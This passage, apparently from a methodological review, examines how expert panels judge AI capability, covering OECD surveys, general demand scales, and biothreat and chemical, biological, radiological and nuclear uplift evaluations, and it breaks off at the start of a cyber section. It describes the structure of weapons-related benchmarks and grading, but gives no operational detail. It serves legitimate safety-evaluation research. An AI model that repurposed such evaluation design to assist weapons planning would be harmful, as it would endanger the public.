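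Advisers to the project also favoured asking the experts how confident they were that the system they had in mind would manage each task. The experts would answer on a scale of probabilities or choose "don't know". This is quick to answer, but it combines the system's ability with the expert's confidence. An expert who is sure that a system would succeed half the time and one who has very little idea could both choose 50%. An organiser who cares about the difference should ask about ability and confidence separately, or at least read the written reasons, which the OECD also collected.

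Baret and colleagues report that the new instructions helped, but the experts still needed a discussion to clear up misunderstandings. A briefing can explain only so much, because people won't read a long document before a long survey.

### Finding enough experts

The adult-skills studies relied on a core group of 10 to 15 experts. To find out whether a much larger panel was feasible, the OECD approached 170 experienced computer scientists and 19 graduate students about the PISA questions. Only 33 people finished the survey, including 15 of the students. Of the scientists, 44 replied to the first email and 18 (11%) finished.

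The OECD randomly divided the 44 experts into four groups of 11 and offered them €800, co-authorship of a report, both, or neither. More than half of those offered only money finished, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship. The group offered both had the highest completion rate. The groups were small, but organizers should probably budget for fees rather than rely on prestige alone. The experts most often said they took part because the assessment itself interested them.

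Baret and colleagues also stress personal recommendations, because the core group had recommended 77% of the scientists who replied. Recommendations clearly helped the OECD find names, but it is much less certain that they made people more willing to reply. The core group had recommended 70% of all the scientists the OECD contacted, and the difference in response rates was not statistically significant.

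Scientists in industry were often uncomfortable taking part because they had to protect business secrets. Baret and colleagues concluded that repeating a large survey regularly would be very difficult, if feasible at all. They were somewhat reassured by evidence that a small panel's combined ratings are much like a large one's.

### Agreement in discussion but not in ratings

The OECD counted how often more than half, or two thirds, of the experts gave the same rating, and measured how much the ratings varied. Between the 2016 pilot and the 2021–22 follow-up, agreement rose on the literacy questions but not on the numeracy questions. Kappa was generally low, and none of the studies produced an overall consensus.

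In 2021 the experts' ratings of the numeracy questions conflicted, but their written reasons and the discussion showed broad agreement about how AI could handle those questions. The conflict came partly from the unclear instructions and partly from the experts' specialities, since someone who works on language may not know how well the latest vision systems read a chart. The experts tended to base their ratings on whichever benchmark results they knew, and nobody can keep up with thousands of benchmarks.

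Baret and colleagues report that a consensus was possible in most cases once they considered the discussions as well as the ratings. That is plausible but hard to check, because nobody filled in the survey again after the discussions, and the OECD's staff had to decide from the conversation what the group thought. The Massachusetts panels avoided this problem by recording ratings before and after discussion. The OECD could have asked for second ratings on only the ten or twenty most contested questions, which busy experts might have been willing to provide.

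The project then turned to direct measures of AI, such as benchmarks, competitions and formal evaluations, because the experts had already been relying on them. Experts still had to find and interpret the relevant results, and they helped develop scales of AI capability. In the OECD's later AI Capability Indicators, expert groups link such evidence to ordered levels. Their task resembles an alignment judge's because they decide which level a given result demonstrates.

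Unlike the OECD, a developer has the model and can run it on a task. It therefore needs a panel to judge what the task requires, rather than to guess whether the model can solve it.

### Eighteen scales of demand

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They separately measured what the models could do by running them.

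Each question got a rating from 0 to 5+ on 18 scales. Eleven of these cover abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten simple additions that must all be right take longer than one and give more chances for a slip, but the arithmetic is no more advanced. The researchers also recorded how hard each question would be to guess. Every scale has a rubric that describes each level and gives three example questions for it.

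Separate scales are useful because a question can demand a lot of one ability and little of another. In a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might be at Level 4 for understanding other minds and Level 0 for reasoning about quantities. They would expect a model whose ability on the first scale is only 2 to fail, however good it is at arithmetic.

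### The knowledge scales, level by level

The five knowledge scales are the easiest to follow because their levels correspond roughly to stages of schooling. On the natural science scale, a question that needs no scientific knowledge is at Level 0, and one that needs elementary-school science is at Level 1. The scale continues through middle school, high school and an undergraduate degree to graduate study at Level 5.

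To make levels comparable across all 18 scales, Zhou and colleagues also tied them to how rare a correct answer is. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l-1) can solve a question at level l. Their stricter rule requires that a random group of 10^l people have at least a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly. They assign the question the highest level that meets this condition, but a larger group is always more likely to include a solver, so they must mean the lowest.

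The stricter rule implies a range for each level. If a share p of people can answer a question, nobody in a group of n can answer it with probability (1 - p)^n. Setting that to 5% gives

p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)

which is 26% for a group of 10 and about 3% for a group of 100. The two rules fit together fairly well:

| Level | Label | Schooling | Rule of thumb | Share of people who can answer, by the stricter rule |
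|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None needed | Everyone | 95% or more |
| 1 | Very low | Elementary | Nearly everyone | 26% to 95% |
| 2 | Low | Middle school | 1 in 10 | 3% to 26% |
| 3 | Intermediate | High school | 1 in 100 | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | High | Undergraduate | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5+ | Very high | Graduate | 1 in 10,000 or fewer | Below 0.03% |

Far more than one person in a thousand has a degree, but only a small share of graduates studied the right subject and still remember the answer. The numbers are still rough, because Zhou and colleagues considered education statistics when they designed the scales but did not give the questions to random samples of the public.

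### How the raters reached a consensus

Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions, 50 for each scale, with at least three questions at every level. Three people rated each question independently, and then the group met. If the highest and lowest ratings were two or more levels apart, the group discussed the question until it agreed. A majority vote settled smaller differences, so ratings of 3, 3 and 4 became a 3.

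They measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which compares the variance of the ratings with the variance there would be if raters picked all the levels equally often at random. With six levels that variance is 2.92, so

r_WG = 1 - (observed variance / 2.92)

Ratings of 3, 3 and 4 have a variance of 0.33 and an r_WG of 0.89, while ratings of 2, 3 and 4 have an r_WG of 0.66. By convention, an r_WG above 0.7 is good. Before the meeting, the average r_WG across the 18 scales was 0.83. It was highest, at 0.91, on three scales, including natural science, and lowest, at 0.70, on social science.

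That convention is too generous for a capability threshold. Two raters who were one level apart on every question would also score 0.83. The index also gives a perfect 1 to raters who call everything Level 3, although the researchers reduced that problem by including questions from every level. They don't report how often two raters chose exactly the same level, which a developer would most want to know if one level separates a safe model from a dangerous one.

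Some raters attributed their disagreements to misreading English terms, and others to lacking the knowledge to judge the hardest questions. Some could not explain their own ratings afterwards, possibly because they were tired. All five raters had co-written the paper, so the study doesn't show whether outsiders would read the rubrics the same way, or whether doctors would agree with the ratings of the medical questions. This could matter considerably, because in a related check a computer scientist reviewed 50 questions whose official answers GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, had flagged as wrong, and was unsure about 62% of them.

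GPT-4o also did the mass rating. A person took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so one person would have needed between 2,900 and 5,800 hours to produce all 289,944 ratings. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with the group's consensus at an average r_WG of 0.86, with a low of 0.75 on applied science. It would also average 0.86 if it were one level off on four out of five questions and matched the consensus exactly on the rest. Its actual differences from the consensus were less regular and included some gaps of two levels or more.

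The choice of model made little difference as long as the model was capable. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2026), reports agreement of 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.74 for a much smaller Llama model.

### Predicting which questions a model will solve

For each of the 15 models, the researchers trained a program to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. They tested the predictions first on held-out questions from the same tasks, then on held-out tasks, and finally on held-out benchmarks.

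Each score below is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model solved than to a randomly chosen question it failed. Guessing would score 0.5. The averages give more weight to the stronger models.

| Basis of the prediction | Same tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scales, plus how hard the question is to guess | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
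| A language model trained on the text of the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| One overall difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Predictions based on the ratings were better than the trained language model's on unfamiliar material, where developers most need them. The predicted probabilities were also accurate, with an average error of about one percentage point on the same tasks and four on new benchmarks. This is good evidence that the ratings track something that makes questions hard for language models, which partly answers the worry that experts' ideas of difficulty might not apply to AI.

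The two bottom rows make the result less impressive. On new benchmarks, GPT-4o's ratings of question difficulty from 1 to 5 achieved about four fifths of the full set of scales' improvement over guessing. For two of the four DeepSeek models tested, these ratings did slightly better than the full set had done in 2025. A program given no information about the abilities a question required still scored 0.74 on the same tasks, because models do worse on questions that are unusual, long or hard to guess. The ability and knowledge scales are informative without those three features, scoring 0.83 on the same tasks and 0.73 on new benchmarks. But a high score for the whole set doesn't prove that each scale measures the ability in its name.

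GPT-4o was both a rater and one of the 15 models, so it might have rated questions as easy because it could answer them. The supplement reports that, on average, GPT-4o's failures were only weakly related to how its ratings differed from the humans'. On individual scales, the correlation ranged from -0.35 to 0.38, but these figures are hard to interpret because each scale had only about 50 questions. DeepSeek-V3's ratings predicted the results about as well as GPT-4o's, which is better evidence that the findings don't depend on GPT-4o rating questions it was also tested on.

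The scale is weakest at the top, because the benchmarks contained few Level 5 questions and the best models often solved them. The human raters and GPT-4o both placed a question about the best spinal treatment for a 68-year-old woman with cancer at Level 5 for applied science, yet GPT-4o answered it correctly. Zhou and colleagues say that either the raters were wrong or something outside the scales affected the answer. The strongest model in the test, a December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of all questions correctly. A developer with a stronger model would need harder questions, because a program can't learn what makes a model fail from questions the model nearly always solves. The researchers propose a second rubric, running from 5 to 10+, for questions that reach the top of the first.

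### Using the scales to check coverage

A threshold panel may find the ratings more useful for describing its tasks than for predicting results. Zhou and colleagues found that civil service examination questions meant to test logical reasoning also rated fairly high on most of the other scales, so a model could fail them for reasons unrelated to logic. Three temporal reasoning benchmarks covered too narrow a range of demands to separate a middling model from a good one. Across the whole collection of benchmarks, few questions required spatial reasoning or an understanding of other people.

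A developer could rate the scenarios behind a threshold and its own tasks on the same scales and look for differences. In the clock example, reassembling the movement takes spatial reasoning, while forty questions about why clocks stop would probably take almost none. Such differences would give judges something concrete to discuss when an organiser asks them about coverage. However, the comparison works only for demands that have a scale, and these scales cover written questions, so they leave out manual skill, images and most of what an AI agent has to do over a long series of steps.

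### Where a danger threshold would fall

The researchers define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it solves half of the questions, counting only questions that place no higher demand on any other scale. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters scored 4.3 for natural science. This score has an advantage over a percentage of correct answers, because repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower the model's average from 62% to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

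If a developer writes a threshold as a number on such a scale, for instance 4.0, its meaning depends on the 50% success rate used to define ability. That rate is a convention, like the 65% in the 1995 mapping study, and it may be wrong for misuse, because a user who can recognise a correct answer can keep asking. At 50% per attempt, three independent attempts produce at least one success 88% of the time, so a model could be dangerous at a level somewhat above its measured ability.

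The prediction test also cannot locate the threshold, because the program that made the predictions uses only the order of the levels. If the researchers had renamed the levels 10, 11, 12, 40, 41 and 90, the program would have made the same predictions. The test shows that Level 4 questions are harder for models than Level 3 questions, but this result would have been the same wherever the dangerous level was.

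The rarity of an ability is also a poor guide to its danger. Very few people can read Sumerian, so a translation exercise might be at Level 5, yet a model that passes it poses no threat. The clock question about likely causes could easily be at Level 3, because perhaps one person in a hundred knows the answer without looking it up. But a model that answers it provides no uplift, since the list of causes is in any beginner's manual.

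The benchmarks contained material such as law exams, olympiad mathematics and chemistry, and the researchers leave scales for safety to future work. To connect a level with a threshold, someone would have to show in trials on a harmless stand-in task that models above the level give people substantial help, while models below it do not.

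## Biological and other mass-casualty weapons: two projects built on expert panels

Zhou and colleagues rated questions that other people had written for other purposes. The organisers of two weapons projects instead asked experts what an attacker would have to do, then built tests around the answers. The research company Nemesys Insights took part in both projects. With Frontier Design Group, it wrote a set of test prompts about bacterial weapons and described the work in three papers in December 2025. It then joined Amazon in a study, released in July 2026, of whether a language model helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.

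### From a threat to 1,010 prompts

Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, object to the long, loosely connected lists of questions in earlier biosecurity benchmarks. A model that fails 75% of the questions could look safe even if the 25% it gets right add up to fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task. Repetition can cause the opposite error. If twenty questions all depend on the same piece of knowledge, a model that acquires it will seem to have made twenty improvements instead of one.

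Their remedy is a hierarchy in which every prompt belongs to a task, and every task belongs to a part of the threat:

| Layer | What it contains | Number | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Broad areas of activity, such as acquisition or production | 9 | The research team, with ten experts |
| Elements | Parts of a category | 27 | The research team, with the same ten experts |
| Tasks | Activities that help an attacker complete an element | 117 | The same ten experts |
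| Queries | Questions an attacker might ask in order to do a task | 1,361, cut from 2,991 | Seven experts and eight non-experts |
| Prompts | The exact wording given to a model | 1,010, cut from over 7,000 | Prompt writers, people playing attackers, and existing benchmarks |

The research team drafted the categories and elements, and the ten experts looked for anything missing or wrong. The experts' current and former employers included the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction, the White House science office and the public health school at Johns Hopkins University. Asking experts what is missing is a good way to find gaps, but people who start from someone else's draft may correct its details more readily than they notice a whole area it left out.

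Ackerman and colleagues say that these experts "contributed to and validated" the scheme, so they were partly checking their own work, like the panelists in Pearson's NAEP review. The organisers could have had a second panel draw up its own list of elements without seeing the first list, then compared the two.

The ten experts then named the tasks, starting with the elements they knew best and the tasks they thought most important. The organisers told them to leave out activities that might be part of many kinds of terrorist attack, and to choose tasks that would remain essential for at least five years. The five-year rule keeps the list usable for longer, but it also discourages experts from choosing tasks that involve new methods, where AI could make a large difference.

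The experts labeled each task "essential" if an attack could not succeed without it, or "preferred but not necessary" if it only improved the chances of success. They also recorded whether the task was technical or operational, whether it applied in all circumstances or only some, and how much AI could help with it, from "none" to "extensive".

This last label helped determine how many people wrote queries for each task in the next stage. Seven experts and eight non-experts wrote the queries. The non-experts, mostly graduate students with little or no technical background in biology, were included to imitate attackers without expertise. Each task went to at least three writers, and tasks labeled as having extensive potential for AI went to five. Ackerman and colleagues admit that the AI label is not definitive. If the experts underestimated what AI could do for a task, fewer people wrote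 queries about it.

Project researchers, not the expert panel, then removed more than half of the queries. They dropped duplicates, unclear queries, questions about terrorism in general, and queries that a person could easily answer without AI. They also set aside some that were specific enough to serve as prompts. Ackerman and colleagues don't report how many queries each rule removed, or whether two people ever applied the rules to the same query, so readers can't tell how much the result depended on individual judgment.

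### What a content validity ratio would have required

Ackerman and colleagues don't report vote counts, a measure of agreement, or how many experts labelled each task, so nobody can calculate a CVR from the paper. The labels "essential" and "preferred but not necessary" look like two of Lawshe's three answers, so a reader could wrongly assume that the tasks had passed something like his test.

Suppose three of the ten experts proposed a task and all three called it essential. If only those three count, the CVR is +1, but three votes are too few for a task to pass. If the other seven count as not voting "essential", the CVR is (3 - 5) / 5 = -0.4. Neither figure is a fair summary, because the seven may never have thought of the task, or may have left that element to colleagues who knew it better.

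To use Lawshe's method, the organisers would have had to separate naming tasks from voting on them. After merging the experts' proposals into one list, they could have asked all ten experts to label all 117 tasks, for a total of 1,170 votes. A task would then need nine "essential" votes to pass. If all ten experts voted by coin toss, about one of the 117 tasks would still pass. With five suitable experts per task, the organisers would need only 585 votes. A task would then need all five votes to be "essential", and between three and four tasks would pass if the experts voted by coin toss. If only four experts knew an element well enough to vote, none of its tasks could pass.

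Experts who vote on everything also have to judge subjects they don't know. An expert on police investigations may have no useful opinion about a laboratory step. The organisers could add a "can't judge" option, report the number of votes behind each label, and treat tasks with fewer than five votes as undecided.

The project's labels have one clear advantage over Lawshe's, because experts could record that a task applied only to certain agents, objectives or routes. A task could therefore be essential on one route and irrelevant on another, which suits thresholds that a model can reach in more than one way. Having only two labels also makes it simpler to account for chance, because someone picking at random would choose "essential" half the time.

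A more serious difference is that the experts judged what an *attacker* must do, which isn't always what a model must help with. Letting down the mainspring is essential to a clock repair, but if the owner has a manual that explains how, a model that can't may still provide all the help the owner needs. So even if a task received ten "essential" votes, a developer couldn't conclude that a model that fails it is below an uplift threshold. The organiser would also have to ask whether the attacker could manage the task without the model.

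### Judging whether a prompt can reveal uplift

The next stage dealt with that question more directly. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes cutting more than 7,000 candidate prompts to 1,010 by removing duplicates, checking the rest for "uplift diagnosticity" and applying general quality controls. A prompt is diagnostic if a good answer would show that a model offers more than existing sources do.

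The test is whether a person can easily answer the prompt with traditional search tools. If so, a model that also answers it has added little. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, list four reasons for including a prompt. Each depends on something that two people might judge differently:

| Reason for including the prompt | What the judgment depends on |
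|---|---|
| The information might not be on the web | How well the person searched |
| Simple searches weren't enough, because the answer also needed analysis | How much analysis a likely attacker could do alone |
| The information was probably available, but finding all of it would take a long time, possibly several hours | How much time an attacker has |
| Traditional search gave an inaccurate answer | Whether the person checking knew the right answer |

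This procedure is better than asking experts to guess whether a prompt is hard to look up, because someone else can repeat the search. An organiser could have two people check a sample of the prompts independently and calculate kappa from their decisions. The result would also have a date, which matters because a prompt stops being diagnostic once someone puts the answer online.

The third reason is the least convincing for a capability threshold. Ackerman and colleagues rightly argue in their first paper that finding information much faster is a form of uplift. But OpenAI's High level requires enabling a novice to do something they otherwise couldn't, which is very different from saving an attacker a few hours. A developer could address this by recording the reason for each prompt and reporting results for the third group separately.

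The choice of search tools also matters, because many search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's baselines exclude such AI tools, so someone who relied on the summaries would reject prompts that can reveal uplift over those baselines.

A prompt can pass the search test and still be unimportant. The name of the apprentice who painted a particular clock's dial may be impossible to find, but nobody needs it to repair the clock. Relevance therefore has to be judged separately, and linking each prompt to a task is supposed to establish it. But a prompt can't be more clearly relevant than its task, so the weakness in the "essential" labels carries over to the prompts.

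Ackerman and colleagues also disagree with the common practice of replacing dangerous agents with safer ones in test questions. Different kinds of information may be public about each agent, so a model's ability with the substitute may not match its ability with the real one. By contrast, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin and colleagues' standard for reporting evaluations, includes sample wording for a test that leaves out pathogens that have served as weapons. In the sample, the test is described as informative despite this omission. Both positions are reasonable, and an alignment judge who knows both kinds of agent could help decide how much a given substitution matters.

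### Experts rate a model's answers

In a pilot, 15 experts rated one model's answers to the prompts. Grading answers is a different task from rating alignment, but the organisers' treatment of disagreement is relevant to both. Each expert rated about 200 to 400 of the 942 answers, an average of roughly three to six ratings per answer. The experts scored accuracy, completeness and danger to the public from 0 to 10, and used other scales for novelty and for how readily a user would accept the answer.

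Ackerman and colleagues took the median score for each answer, discarded any score more than a quarter of the scale away from it, and then calculated a new median. On a scale from 0 to 10, ratings of 3, 8 and 9 have a median of 8, so the rule discards the 3. That score may have been a slip, or it may have come from the only expert who noticed a serious mistake. If four experts give 1, 2, 8 and 9, the median is 5 and the rule discards all four scores.

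The rule moved medians by less than 2%, which is reassuring about the averages but doesn't show how often the experts disagreed. Ackerman and colleagues report no agreement coefficient and no count of discarded scores, though either would have been easy to calculate. They say the Delphi method, an alternative, would have produced more convergence but taken more time.

The way the organisers combined the scales mattered much more. About 88% of the answers scored at least 6 for accuracy, but only 10% scored at least 6 on all three scales of accuracy, completeness and danger. Under a looser rule, which required either a high danger score or high scores for both accuracy and completeness, 47.6% of the answers qualified. The breakdown by category can't be right, though, because it gives at least 75.9% for every category under the same rule. The category figures seem to count every answer with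 a high accuracy score. As a result, every category gets an F, while the model as a whole gets a C.

The pilot also gives a reason to question the search test. On prompts that asked for information that might not have been on the web, experts rated 90% of the answers at least 6 for accuracy. The model may have reasoned its way to good answers, the information may have been online after all, or the experts may have had no reliable source to check the answers against.

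### Splitting a threshold into criteria

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, started from the wording of thresholds. Amazon's own safety framework refers to a "non-subject matter expert", to "interactive instruction" and to a model that helps people "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. The researchers worked with weapons experts, who are among the paper's co-authors, to turn such phrases into criteria that they could test separately:

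| Criterion | What it requires | How the study decided |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert users | Participants have some technical education, but very little | Minimum and maximum qualifications |
| Scope of the attack | The test covers the main stages of production and deployment | Scenarios written in advance |
| Scope of the weapons | The scenarios are on a mass-casualty scale | Scenarios written in advance |
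| Material uplift | The model improves people's plans beyond what public tools allow | Experts' scores for plans made with and without the model |
| Expert-level instruction | The model teaches as well as an experienced teacher with a PhD | Experts' ratings |
| Detailed instruction | The model explains how to do something | A keyword search |
| Reliability | Users succeed often enough | Experts' estimates, compared with past cases |

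A judge can more easily give a clear answer to each of these than to a whole threshold, and readers can see which part of the threshold a result concerns. The numbering is less helpful because reliability and several other criteria are numbered differently across the paper.

An appendix compares the criteria with frameworks from Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and with guidance from NIST, the American standards agency. Gupta and colleagues judged whether each criterion was explicit, partly present or absent in each document. These are also alignment ratings, but of criteria rather than tasks, and the paper reports no second rater or agreement between raters. The comparison uses Anthropic's 2023 policy and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, which both companies have since revised.

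Some criteria fit most of the documents well. Several developers refer to users with limited expertise, and most require uplift relative to some baseline. The reliability criterion fits badly. The main text presents it as a common requirement, but according to the appendix, only Amazon's framework states it explicitly for these weapons. Google DeepMind's framework also has no equivalent of the criterion for detailed instruction.

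This affects the study's conclusions because the researchers declare that uplift has occurred only if a model exceeds all four capability criteria, the last four in the table. Adding a criterion can only make that verdict less likely. If a model is above the threshold and each of four independent tests has an 80% chance of showing it, all four will show it only 41% of the time. Another developer that adopted the whole set would apply a stricter rule than its own threshold contains, which would increase the risk of false reassurance.

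### Who counts as an expert and who as a novice

The study recruited 46 technical experts to judge the science in the plans and 32 operational experts to judge matters such as avoiding the police. Each had to meet at least one condition:

| Technical experts | Operational experts |
|---|---|
| A PhD in the relevant field, completed or at an advanced stage | A PhD on the tactics of terrorists, organised criminals or similar groups, completed or at an advanced stage |
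| Specific expertise in these weapons | Substantial peer-reviewed work on the subject |
| For radiological and nuclear plans, decades in technical jobs at a nuclear reactor | Significant experience, typically ten years or more, in related military, intelligence or police work |

Publishing the rules is good practice, but an expert needs to meet only one of them, so those who qualify can have very different knowledge. A doctoral student in chemistry could qualify without having studied weapons. Gupta and colleagues don't report how many people met each rule, or whether those groups gave different ratings. The California study of mathematics judges suggests that their ratings might have differed.

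The technical panels had 12 chemical, 12 biological, 11 radiological and 11 nuclear experts. Adding the 32 operational experts makes 78, but the paper gives a total of 67. It says that the radiological and nuclear experts largely overlapped, and 67 is correct if the same 11 people served on both panels.

Credentials don't guarantee that someone can do a task. For *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology and two years of programming. They checked the candidates' résumés and gave participants up to five hours for each of three tasks, on which the average scores were 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1. Although the participants weren't judging the tasks and their combination of biology and programming was unusual, their results suggest that judges who only read a task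 could misjudge its difficulty. It would be worth having some judges try a harmless version.

Liu and colleagues use a program instead of experts to grade each answer, because they consider this more objective and reproducible. A program can check an answer when a correct one has properties it can test. It couldn't decide whether a written plan would work, so Gupta and colleagues needed a panel.

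Gupta and colleagues limited how much training the people who wrote the plans could have. Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological groups had to have passed at least one relevant college-level course, but couldn't have finished a degree in the field. The researchers reasoned that people without any training couldn't act on a model's advice, while people with more training than this would already have the ability in question. The nuclear group had no minimum, and its participants could have taken at most two relevant courses.

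The sample wording in *STREAM (ChemBio)* defines a novice as someone with no more than an undergraduate degree in a scientific or technical subject. A biology graduate would be a novice under that definition but too qualified for Amazon's biological group. An alignment judge who places a task at "novice" level needs to know which definition applies, because a graduate may easily complete a task that someone who has taken one course cannot.

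### When the experts disagreed

Two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. If two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on a probability estimate, the organisers added another expert to adjudicate. Each plan therefore had four to six graders.

The organisers averaged the adjudicator's score with the others instead of letting it settle the dispute, as an adjudicator's decision normally would. If two experts give a plan 2 and 8, the average is 5. An adjudicator who also gives it 8 raises the average to 6, but the 2 still counts for a third of the result, even though it may be wrong.

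The trigger also misses disagreements that are large compared with the effects the study was designed to detect. A statistically significant difference of one point on the 11-point scale is enough to count as material uplift. Two experts who score a plan 4 and 6 differ by twice that, but their disagreement doesn't bring in an adjudicator. Averaging over dozens of plans removes much of this noise, as long as strict and lenient graders score similar proportions of plans made with and without the model.

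The instructions to technical experts also left room for careful graders to disagree. Graders were told not to fill in missing details. But because participants had worked under time pressure, graders were also told not to penalise a brief list of steps if they were "relatively certain" that the writer could have explained more. Another instruction was clearer and is worth copying. When grading one stage of a plan, experts had to assume that all earlier stages had succeeded, so that one mistake didn't lower the score of everything after it.

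Neither the main text nor the appendices give a coefficient of agreement, and Gupta and colleagues don't report how often they called in an adjudicator. The appendices do contain a useful comparison, because technical and operational experts answered the same questions about whole plans that participants had made with the model's help. These are their average estimates of the probability of success, with the cut-offs that the study derived from past cases:

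| Estimate | Technical experts | Operational experts | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, delivery | 11% | 23% | 55% |
| Chemical, mass casualties | 11% | 19% | 3% |
| Biological, delivery | 7% | 25% | 26% |
| Biological, mass casualties | 2.6% | 19.6% | 4% |
| Radiological, delivery | 23% | 25% | 7% |
| Radiological, mass casualties | 21% | 21% | 2% |
| Nuclear, delivery of material | 8% | 14% | 17% |

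The groups agreed closely about radiological plans but were far apart on biological ones, where the operational experts' estimate of mass casualties was more than seven times as high. A likely reason is that operational experts, such as former police officers, couldn't recognize errors in the biology and so didn't lower their estimates to account for them.

Gupta and colleagues used the lower of the two averages, which makes sense if a plan fails whenever either its science or its execution fails. This choice changes one result in the table, because the technical experts rated the biological plans below the cut-off for mass casualties and the operational experts rated them well above it. Both groups rated those plans below the cut-off for delivery, so the plans wouldn't have fully met the reliability criterion whichever average was used.

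Simpler questions might have reduced the disagreement. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI developer, describes a trial with 20 participants in which graders marked each plan pass or fail on 14 indicators. Graders should agree more easily on whether a plan meets a specific condition than on whether it deserves a 4 or a 6. But somebody still has to choose the indicators and weight them by importance, which takes the same kind of expert judgment. Reflection concluded that neither of the models it compared offered material uplift, although a trial that small could easily miss a real effect.

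### Cut-offs chosen in discussion

Gupta and colleagues chose two of their cut-offs in discussion with the experts. A model exceeds the criterion for expert-level instruction if at least 10% of the rated material is expert-level or better. It exceeds the criterion for detailed instruction if it gives such instruction in more than 70% of the plans people made with its help.

The paper doesn't report what cut-offs individual experts proposed or how they reached agreement. The shares for expert-level instruction were 69% for the chemical plans, 68% for radiological, 26% for nuclear and 19% for biological, so all four exceeded the 10% cut-off. At 20%, the biological plans would have fallen short, and at 50% the nuclear ones would have too. Gupta and colleagues concluded that expert-level instruction is a basic ability of such models and doesn't distinguish one domain from another, but that conclusion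 depends partly on the low cut-off. It also isn't entirely clear what the experts rated, since the paper refers to plans in one sentence and sampled conversations in the next.

The 70% cut-off hardly mattered, because the results were between 96% and 97.8%. A conversation qualified if it contained a response with at least one word typical of instructions, such as "steps", and at least one technical word, such as "gram", so a cake recipe would pass. Experts helped set the cut-off, but it would have been more useful for them to read a sample of the conversations and check whether the keyword search found what the criterion describes.

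The cut-offs for reliability come from databases of past plots, which is less arbitrary than setting them by discussion but creates other problems. None of the 89 biological plots the researchers counted had caused 100 casualties, so they set a limit of 4% based on the four that caused at least ten. The estimates in the table also cover only plans that people made with the model. People without it might have produced plans above the same cut-offs, in which case exceeding them would not indicate uplift.

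To assess material uplift, the study compared 527 participants' plans in two ways. It compared plans made with the model to plans made with only internet search, and it measured how much people improved their earlier plans once they could use the model. Only the radiological results met the criteria for material uplift and reliability. After the developer added safeguards, follow-up tests no longer exceeded the thresholds.

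### Judges who have never carried out an attack

Both projects face the objection that none of their judges has done what they are judging. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody on the research team or among the participants has planned or carried out a biological attack, so they all had to reason from past cases and general knowledge. They cite a warning by Barnett and Thiergart (2024) that evaluators must be at least as good as attackers at finding ways to misuse a model.

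Their main answer is that the experts had assessed real threats for governments or studied past cases closely, so they probably knew more about the subject than most attackers do. That is plausible, and scientists also know much of the technical work behind such weapons first-hand because it has legitimate uses. This answers the objection fairly well for judgments of relevance and level, where the judge has a specific task to consider.

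It is much less convincing for coverage. An attacker needs to find only one route that works, while the panel has to think of every route that matters. The past cases are also a biased guide, because they include only discovered plots, many of which failed. Ackerman and colleagues concede that attackers may be more motivated than researchers to find unusual approaches, so they don't consider a benchmark sufficient without red teaming, in which people play the attackers and can try things no expert listed.

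They also argue that including non-experts makes the queries more like those of an unskilled attacker. That probably helped with the wording of basic questions. But their examples of non-experts include a doctoral student in criminology and terrorism and a master's student in nonproliferation and terrorism. These students may have known little biology, but they knew far more about attacks than an ordinary novice.

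In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues accept that the experts' estimates are projections, because nobody can ethically carry out the plans to see which would succeed. They call this an irreducible limit of such research and recommend better harmless substitutes, which could also be used to test the experts' judgement. They list a 2026 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues in which 153 novices attempted biology work, which found no significant uplift on its main measure. Before such a trial, organisers could ask a panel to predict how many novices will complete each step, with and without a model. Inaccurate predictions would be a strong reason to give the panel's estimates less weight, although accurate ones wouldn't prove that the same experts can judge a weapons task.

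## Offensive-cyber tasks: difficulty levels and what a solved task implies

In cybersecurity, a model can attack a practice system without harming anyone, and a computer can check whether it succeeded, whereas the weapons experts had to imagine whether a plan would work. Many of the tests are capture-the-flag tasks, puzzles in the style of hacking competitions in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Evaluators still need experts to decide what a solved task implies about a threshold, and they have done this in two ways. Some evaluators rate the difficulty of each task and report how far up the scale a model gets. Others ask security experts how much a model that can solve a particular task would help a real attacker.

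### From success rates to a capability level

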